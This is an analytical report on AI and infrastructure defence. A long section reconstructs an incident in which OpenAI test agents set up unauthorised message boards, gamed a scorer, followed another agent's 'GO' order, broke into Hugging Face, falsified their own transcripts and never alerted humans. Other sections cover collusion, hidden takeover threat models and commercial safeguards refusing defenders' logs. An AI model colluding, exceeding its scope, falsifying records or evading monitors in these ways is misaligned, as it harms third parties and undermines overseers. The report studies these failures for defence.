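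But giving defensive AI the authority to act also creates risks. Nouri wants to embed it directly in industrial control systems and let it respond before people know that anything is wrong. Like any other AI installed there, it could make errors or come under hostile control. Nouri therefore insists that operators protect and test it as carefully as other national-security equipment. A safer design would let the AI read data and sound an alarm but leave the plant's simpler safeguards to shut the process down. This response would be slower, so the design suits a waterworks with a full storage tank better than a power grid.

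### Would AI systems side with one another?

AI systems with the ability and authority to stop a hostile AI would be no use if they joined it instead. According to Thiessen, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that AI systems will cooperate with each other but not with people. Thiessen thinks this is probably true but finds it less persuasive than his own argument about how difficult defence is.

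There are serious reasons to expect AI systems to ally with one another. Copies of one model may have the same aims, so they wouldn't need to bargain. Systems with different aims could still share an interest in avoiding being retrained or deleted, since people can do either to any of them.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that current law makes conflict between humans and AI systems likely. They think the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and go to court, as companies can. This would give AI systems something to lose, and so more reason to keep the peace.

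Salib and Goldstein's argument is about humans and AI systems in general, not about whether one AI would help another. But if many AI systems owned property, one that tried to seize everything would threaten the others as well as people, and the others might oppose it for their own sake. Property rights would also give a hostile AI money that it could use to hire people.

If AI systems with different aims allied against people and won, they would then compete for the same chips and electricity. The strongest could turn on the others, and no court would remain to enforce their agreement. An AI invited to join the alliance would have to consider this risk and what it could gain by reporting the plot.

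Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 100 to an AI that joined it, a failed one would be worth nothing, and the chance of success is 30%. Joining is then worth 30 on average, so the AI should report the plot if the reward for doing so is worth more than 30 to it. Brin's proposed rewards of memory and processing power rely on this reasoning. However, the reward might have to be very large if only control of the whole world would satisfy the AI's aims.

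Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. If ten systems are in the plot and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 60% chance that none does. With 100 systems, the chance falls to 0.6%. These figures again assume that the systems decide independently. A hundred copies with a shared origin might reason in the same way and all stay silent.

Barten and Martin suggest blocking or monitoring the channels through which AI systems communicate. Another protection is to use systems too simple to conspire. A program that only recognises unusual voltages can't understand a hostile AI's offer to share power, though an attacker might still trick or disable it. Possible alliances are therefore a bigger problem for Altman's world of highly capable general-purpose systems than for Nouri's narrow detectors.

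An AI that earns more memory for each report also has a reason to accuse innocent systems, or to provoke bad behaviour and then report it. Human courts have similar problems with paid informants, and judges have to decide whom to believe. Brin deliberately leaves the design of the court open. If AI systems become too fast and complex for people to follow, as he expects, it isn't clear how people could judge their accusations.

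He hopes that AI systems will choose to keep this kind of competition because it has made human societies more creative than top-down rule has. Yet he admits that powerful people constantly try to escape it, and a powerful AI might do the same. What AI systems would choose depends on how developers train them. Theory can't settle that question, but experiments with current systems offer some evidence.

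### A hostile system that waits

Even willing defenders could act too late. In one of Barten and Martin's scenarios, a hostile AI behaves well for years while companies and governments come to rely on it. It gains access to factories and perhaps to the armed forces, and attacks only when it is confident of winning. Until then, an AI police force may have no crime to investigate, and a detector may have no unusual behaviour to find.

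However, waiting is also risky for the hostile AI, because its developer may replace it with a newer model or better safety tests may expose it. Barten and Martin quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that an AI facing replacement within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". An early attack by a relatively weak system would give defenders a better chance of stopping it and would warn people about what stronger systems might do.

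A hostile AI also risks detection while it prepares. If it secretly copies itself or gathers money, and defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each month, they have about a 52% chance of catching it within three years. But defenders can't catch an AI this way if it does nothing suspicious, however many systems monitor it. The best protection against such an AI is to limit how much access it gains while it seems trustworthy, which doesn't require another AI.

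People's response to an alarm could also help the attacker. If governments reacted to one hostile AI by switching off every AI system they could reach, they would disable the benign ones too, while hidden copies of the hostile one might keep running. A defence that relies on AI therefore needs a way to isolate the suspect system without shutting down the systems that found it.

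## Whether defenders of infrastructure can use AI as fast as attackers

An AI system that finds software flaws helps both attackers, who want to exploit them, and defenders, who want to repair them. Which side gains more depends on how many flaws each finds and, for infrastructure, on how long repairs take to reach the equipment.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when an attacker and a defender increase their investments in the same proportion. They find that in several kinds of conflict, these increases help the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a country that walls off half its border gains little, because an invader can go around the wall, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first.

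Their model of software flaws has the same pattern. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them at random while the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, so he can expect *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws. The last column assumes instead that defenders repair only a quarter of the flaws they find.

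| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable if defenders repair a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that defenders repair every flaw they find. The attacker then has the most flaws to use when each side has found half of them, and none once defenders have found them all. But if each side finds *x* of the *N* flaws and defenders repair only a share *f* of those they find, the attacker can use *x*(1 − *fx*/*N*) flaws. When *f* is below one half, this number keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. Better tools for finding flaws therefore favour defenders in the long run only if defenders also repair enough of what they find.

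The model also assumes the two sides search for flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might lead both sides to find more of the same flaws, which would help defenders by leaving attackers with fewer flaws that only they know about.

Another assumption is that no new flaws appear. Joshua Corman, who leads a project to protect the water supply of US hospitals, cited predictions in his testimony to Congress that generative AI will increase the amount of computer code about tenfold over several years (*Research-Driven Resilience*, 2026). That would probably add many flaws. However, an industrial controller that stays in service for 15 years runs much the same code throughout, so defenders have a better chance of finding most of its flaws.

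Some people doubt that the balance between attack and defence will shift very far. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares worries about such a shift to the failed predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. If the comparison is right, cheaper attacks will lead people to spend more on defence. Tabarrok has also argued that the balance rarely changes, based partly on evidence that the rate of deaths in war has no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance.

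Even if the economy as a whole adjusts, water companies may adjust slowly. Corman notes that regulators tightly control what most of these companies can charge, which makes it hard for them to pay for new technology.

### What each side has in its favour

Defenders can read a product's source code and a plant's logs, which outside attackers usually don't have. Defenders may also get a new AI model before attackers do. Once a flaw is repaired, attackers can no longer use it, no matter how many AI agents they run.

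In infrastructure, however, these advantages belong to different organisations. The manufacturer has the source code for a controller, an AI company decides who gets its newest model, and the utility has the logs (if the equipment keeps any) and has to install the repair. A delay by any of them leaves the plant exposed.

Attackers need only one usable flaw and can choose the plant where it is easiest to exploit. They also do not have to keep the plant running, so they can skip the testing that slows a utility's repairs.

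Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) add in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers can tolerate frequent failures. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers concentrated on valuable targets or used generic tools. Suppose a successful attack on a small utility earns $10,000 and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. Each attempt then earns $100 on average. An attacker would lose money by paying an expert $2,000 per attempt but would profit by using an AI agent that costs $20 per attempt.

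The Center for AI Safety describes an analysis that applies this reasoning to US water systems. Each system serves too few people to be worth much of a human hacker's effort, but AI could make it practical to attack many at once. The Center concludes that the balance currently favours attackers. This argument about effort is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

The Center also reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers who use AI now launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Taiwanese researchers say the hackers mostly use DeepSeek, which is less capable than the best models but cheaper and less likely to refuse. Giving defenders the best models first therefore won't keep the number of attacks from rising.

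Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to develop AI that can attack, so that they can find the likely routes into their own systems before attackers do. They would restrict such agents to audited test environments. This restriction is sensible for a waterworks, where an unexpected command can disrupt the equipment, but few small utilities have a spare copy of their plant to test on.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

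AI can repair software well in a contest. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems competed to find and fix flaws. They found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11.

Outside a contest, somebody has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. The best evidence of how quickly this happens comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public but gave it to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. OpenAI announced a similar programme. In October, Anthropic opened a wider scheme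 in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Organisations that controlled their own code could repair it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

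Repairs to open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
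| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about 3 patches a day. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in total. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real.

Outsiders have questioned these figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found in September that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its itemised ledger showed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his comparison against the ledger.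 In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) had already complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

The slow repairs may be less alarming than they look. If about half the supposedly serious flaws are minor, maintainers can reasonably leave some for later. Many reports are also recent, and Anthropic acknowledges that it misses repairs that maintainers don't announce. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so different searchers find some of the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expected.

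But 12% is still far below the 50% at which the modified model starts to favour defenders. This count also includes every patch that maintainers have released, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed them.

### Why repairs reach plants late

Corman testified in May that Project Glasswing's early access included no makers of industrial control systems. He didn't blame Anthropic in particular, because he thinks most cybersecurity work favours office technology and large companies. Manufacturers may have since gained access through the wider scheme.

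Defenders can also benefit indirectly, because many industrial products contain open-source software. Anthropic's public list includes a serious flaw in open62541, a free software library that industrial devices can use to exchange data. But Corman warns that manufacturers and operators often don't know which libraries are inside older equipment, so a flaw may remain in that equipment even after the library's maintainers have fixed it.

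A repair then has to go through several organisations. Suppose the library's maintainers take 14 days to fix a flaw, the manufacturer takes 45 days to update its controller, the utility takes 31 days to test the update, and the next planned shutdown is 90 days after that. The plant is exposed for 180 days. If AI cut the first step to one day, it would still be exposed for 167. AI could also speed up the manufacturer's work and some of the testing, but the utility would still have to wait for a planned shutdown because the town needs water.

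Some equipment will never get a patch. In POWER, Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, predicts a glut of unsupported software and firmware as manufacturers concentrate on their current products. He says AI can find and exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. His company has a commercial interest in selling industrial security, but much of his advice is to use ordinary measures that work without a patch, such as firewalls, separate networks and lists of approved programs.

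Small utilities often have nobody to carry out these measures. Utilities that serve fewer than 3,300 people make up 90% of the US water sector, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank. Corman describes utilities where the superintendent also handles groundskeeping and IT. Only about 420 of the country's 53,000 community water systems belong to the sector's main group for sharing threat warnings. In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) finds a similar weakness in small and mid-sized companies, which often lack round-the-clock security staff.

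So AI is common at the companies that write software but scarce at the plants that need protection. A plant superintendent might well have a chatbot on his phone that could explain a warning about his controllers, but he would still have to see the warning, find out whether it applied to his equipment and arrange the repair.

### How long a plant stays exposed

A simple model shows how much these delays matter. Suppose a plant would suffer an average of *r* successful attacks per day while a flaw is open, and the flaw stays open for *T* days. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − exp(−*rT*). The rates in the table are illustrative.

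| Days until repair (*T*) | Chance of compromise at *r* = 0.005 | Chance if AI raises *r* fivefold to 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 14 | 7% | 30% |
| 36 | 16% | 59% |
| 180 | 59% | 99% |

The risk depends only on the product of *r* and *T*, so if AI makes successful attacks five times as frequent, defenders have to make repairs in a fifth of the time to keep the risk the same. A plant that used to take 180 days to make a repair would have to do it in 36. A plant that used to take 14 days, and so had a 7% risk, would have to finish in less than three, which is far too soon to wait for most planned shutdowns.

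The model treats *r* as constant, but it probably rises when a flaw becomes public. Koch points out that attackers can use published warnings to exploit known flaws, and AI makes this faster. Suppose *r* is 0.001 while a flaw is secret and 0.01 after publication. Over 180 days, a plant with the secret flaw has a 16% chance of compromise. If defenders find and publish the flaw, a plant that installs the repair in 14 days has a 13% chance and is then permanently safe from that flaw. A plant that takes 180 days has an 83% chance. So defenders who use AI to find and publish flaws protect the plants that repair quickly but can make the slow ones less safe.

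Some flaws that defenders find would have become public anyway, and secrecy offers little protection if attackers have the same tools. Defenders should keep looking for flaws, but warn the owners of equipment that is slow to patch early enough for them to protect it in another way. This model counts any successful intrusion as a "compromise", even if the intruder does no serious harm.

### Bringing help to small utilities

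The US government is trying to bring AI to the water utilities that lack it. On 31 August 2026, after a wave of attacks on water systems, it launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and several security companies will provide free AI and security tools. According to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, participating utilities will get assessments of their systems and hands-on help with repairs. CyberScoop reports that the companies will also test the utilities' defences by trying to break in.

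The pilot is due to run until about the end of February 2027, so it is too early to judge its effect. The launch announcement doesn't state how many utilities will take part or how officials will measure success. Comparing how many days participating utilities and similar utilities outside the programme take to fix a flaw would reveal more than counting the flaws found.

WaterWorld's *Trump administration launches Texas water cybersecurity pilot* mentions plans to expand the programme nationally, but Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems. If the pilot reached 200 of them every six months, covering the state would take more than 18 years. AI could speed this up by automating assessments. Many utilities also share equipment and contractors, so one repair might protect several of them.

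Free tools may also go unused without people to help install them. Corman quotes a finding by the Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit, that free resources alone rarely improve how utilities operate. Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) describes an earlier pilot by Microsoft and the Institute that combined training with coaching from people. Watershed 250's hands-on help with repairs may therefore be more valuable than its AI.

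### Disconnecting equipment and running it by hand

Utilities can also protect themselves without AI by removing connections that attackers use. In the exposure model, this lowers *r* instead of *T*. If disconnecting a controller from the internet cut *r* from 0.025 to 0.0001, a flaw that stayed open for 180 days would give a 1.8% chance of compromise. That is lower than the chance with a 14-day repair at the original, slower attack rate. Unlike a patch, disconnection also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

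Corman recommends this for many water systems, at least for now. He argues that a utility that can't afford to protect a device shouldn't connect it. He also recommends safety devices with no network connection, such as mechanical arrestors that stop a surge in pressure from damaging pipes. These limit the damage even if an intruder has full control of the pumps. His project is working with about a dozen communities to install such protections for their hospitals. Most of these hospitals can operate for only two to four hours without water. In one community, engineers identified five possible improvements.

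Some evidence suggests that manual control works. Corman testified that in most publicly known cases where hackers reached a water system's controls, someone stopped them before they could do significant harm or operators limited the damage by hand. But he said this in May, before the July attacks disrupted water supplies in several states. Small attacks are also weak evidence of how well operators would cope if many sites failed together.

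Disconnection has costs as well:

- A small utility may not be able to pay someone to visit every pump.
- Some newer equipment doesn't work without the internet or has no manual controls.
- Manual operation requires experienced people, and 57% of US water operators expect to retire within ten years.
- A plant that cuts every connection also loses outside monitoring, including any defensive AI that runs elsewhere. A link that only sends data out would avoid most of this loss.

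Isolation can fail too. Stuxnet reached the centrifuges at Natanz even though their control network wasn't connected to the internet. But an attacker who has to get into each site physically, or through a contractor's laptop, loses much of the advantage of running thousands of AI agents cheaply.

This defence suits a small waterworks much better than a power grid, which people can't balance by hand and which needs connections to hundreds of distant substations. Large grid operators are also more likely to have the staff to use defensive AI well. The small water companies least able to use AI are often those that could most easily do without the connection.

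## Whether AI systems notice, report and resist other AI systems that misbehave

A defensive AI is useful only if it recognises another system's misbehaviour and reports or resists it. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents shared a message board that contained plans for an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the agents active at the time joined the attack, and none is known to have told a human.

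The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI published its own account on the same day.

### How the attack began

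OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some may be impossible.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. It ran them without some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

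On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved.

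The agents soon worked out the correct flags without exploiting the flaws. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. Early on Saturday 11 July, it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help, and about 700 took part in total. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

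### Most agents recognised the wrongdoing

The agents often knew that they were doing something wrong. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents frequently said their behaviour was unintended, and found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it."

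Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined it. The others, at most about 50, didn't necessarily refuse, since some may have been busy or have stopped running before they could join.

A few agents clearly refused. Wijk and colleagues found one that described another agent's actions as malicious and took no part in them. OpenAI quotes reasoning from agents that "walked away", one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk. It still kept using its stolen login.

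Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One asked on the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, using a computer that the agents had hijacked. Another agent vetoed the misleading email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected had helped start the break-in by finding the logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

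OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. If so, this was the closest the incident came to one AI system fighting another on behalf of people. But in the message OpenAI quotes as an example, the agent only declines to take part. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many agents intervened, and they didn't stop the attack.

Agents could also drop their objections quickly. One agent paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't harm Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it. If an AI guard were this easy to persuade, a hostile AI could disable it by giving it orders.

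### Shared interests mattered more than loyalty

An AI system analysed why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain logins or computers that others could share | 66 |
| To explore whatever was available | 44 |
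| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the software that its task required it to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications closely, so small differences mean little. But the pattern suggests that most agents joined because they expected the attack to help them pass the test. Only about a fifth gave helping other agents as a reason. The agents had the same problem and thought the same information would solve it, so their joining the attack is weak evidence that AI systems naturally side with one another against people. An AI guarding a waterworks wouldn't be trying to pass a test, so it would lack these agents' main motive.

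However, the agents did help one another when they had little to gain. They shared discoveries freely, and some agents near the end of their runs volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances. Many of them believed that the scorer would reject them anyway. One agent with a lot of computing time left hesitated, and others told it to sacrifice itself. It agreed, reasoning that its prospects were already close to zero.

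OpenAI's training may explain much of this helpfulness. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it found that serious unauthorised communication became more common during one training run. If training caused the behaviour, different training might prevent it. OpenAI is now trying to teach its models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

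The agents' cooperation was also far from perfect. Some ignored requests to pause, and others complained that someone had overwritten their work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using digital signatures to prove who they were. The agents still broke into a company despite this suspicion and conflict, which can make a conspiracy harder to sustain.

One coordinator was unusually influential. It sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. A defender that identified and stopped this coordinator might have disrupted much of the early effort, although other agents led the attack on Hugging Face itself.

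### No agent is known to have alerted a human

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system search all their transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. It flagged ten cases, of which three to six were real. None of those agents raised an alarm.

Their reasons varied. One decided that reporting exposed logins wasn't its task. Another said it had no user to notify. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as if the agents there were the proper authority. One agent asked the board for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

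The agents had no official way to report problems, but that only partly excuses them. They had reached the internet, and at least one had found a way to send email. But emailing a warning would have meant using the hijacked computer without authorisation. An AI system acting as a guard needs a reporting channel it has permission to use and clear instructions about when to use it. These agents had neither, and OpenAI had told them to attack software rather than protect it.

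Even so, their silence weakens the argument that having many AI systems provides safety. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 0.25% chance of alerting a human, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.9975¹²⁰⁰). Either the chance was even lower, or the agents stayed silent for a shared reason, such as their training, their goal or the lack of a channel. A shared reason would make them like the 50 detectors that behave as one, on a much larger scale, and another thousand copies might not have produced any warning.

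The investigators could have missed an alert, because they estimate that their transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But an alert that reached a person should also have left a trace at OpenAI or Hugging Face, and neither company has mentioned one.

Their investigation had other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. They concentrated on 7–13 July, when many of the key events took place, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They couldn't run new experiments on the research model because OpenAI had locked it away, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future,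 and that this affected some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their main conclusions.

They also weren't asked to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An agent that keeps quiet about a stolen dataset might still report an attempt to poison a town's water, but the incident can't show whether it would.

### How people detected and stopped the attack

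People had several chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face. The table combines the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI saw an agent doing this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package store | A security tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
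| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package store | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its tests |
| 8–10 July | Built a new board and found Hugging Face logins | OpenAI is not known to have responded |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out |
| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool raised an alert on 19 July |
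| 20 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut down the tests | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

The staff who responded to the June alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the package store as a message board. This behaviour later made the attack possible, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the outage a week later didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. More detectors wouldn't have helped much if people had responded to their alerts in the same way.

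Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts through security data with first alerting the company to the intrusion. AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers in hours, when this would usually have taken days. The company replaced the stolen logins, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines.

But the defence wasn't fast enough to prevent the break-in. An agent first read files from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, and the company locked the agents out on Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people had been slow to respond over the weekend. A two-day delay might be tolerable for a company that stores datasets, but it would be disastrous on a power grid.

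Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on Sunday, many of the agents stopped running at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that an AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack had already slowed considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

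When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that it was responsible. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found out it was responsible on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some logins its agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picked this out as his favourite detail of the story.

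### When safe AI refuses to help the defender

Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish a company investigating a break-in from a criminal planning one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Running the model there also kept the stolen logins in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

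A safe AI system will not necessarily help defenders stop a dangerous one, because it may refuse to look at evidence of an attack. AI companies could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders greater access. But a small water company that has never applied for such access, and has no computers powerful enough to run its own model, would be in a worse position than Hugging Face.

### Would AI guards behave differently?

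The strongest reason to expect guards to behave better is that instructions seem to matter a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into systems outside their task. It found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. The experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

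Even a reduction that large might not be enough. If it had applied to all 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. They would have had much less help, but a single agent found both the logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

Models that review other agents' actions also did well in OpenAI's later tests. Its "auto-review" system asks a second model to check risky actions before an agent carries them out. According to OpenAI, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript the company tested. Unlike the agents on the message board, the reviewer had a clear job and no task of its own to pass.

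OpenAI also has AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. The team would also have had to act on the alert, which didn't happen in June. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

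AI performed less well as a reviewer in the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The reviewing model often accepted the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent used stolen logins to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description, but the analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The model also made mistakes that the investigators thought a reasonable human researcher would have avoided.

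A model that takes part in an attack can also help people investigate it, but giving the model a new role doesn't guarantee good judgement. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing the model's instructions. Checking its work with a model from another developer would also have been useful, because that model might not have made the same mistakes. Hugging Face had this independence by accident, because it used a different company's model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents.

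An AI guard would also have to resist deception. The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but rarely about how to hide from people. At least 20% showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying parts of them. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious test changes, though they might have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, unless the monitors use a separate record. An AI guard that reads only a falsified log could report that everything is normal, so a guard at an industrial plant should have at least one source of information that the system it watches can't change, such as a separate pressure sensor.

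It is harder to predict whether guards from different developers would fail together. The agents in the attack came from one company and had the same goal, so their similar behaviour isn't surprising. On 19 July, copies of a different OpenAI research model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind. The keys were evidence of a break-in, but the copies used them to regain administrator access to the package store.

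Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other developers' agents created similar unauthorised message boards. This limited evidence suggests that agents from different developers may share a tendency to find and communicate with one another, but it doesn't show that they would join an attack or keep quiet about one.

A direct test would give agents from several developers the job of guarding a simulated plant, with permission to contact its operators. Another agent would break the rules and try to persuade the guards to help or stay silent. The most useful measurement would be how often all the guards failed in the same case, since extra guards add little protection if they miss the same attacks.
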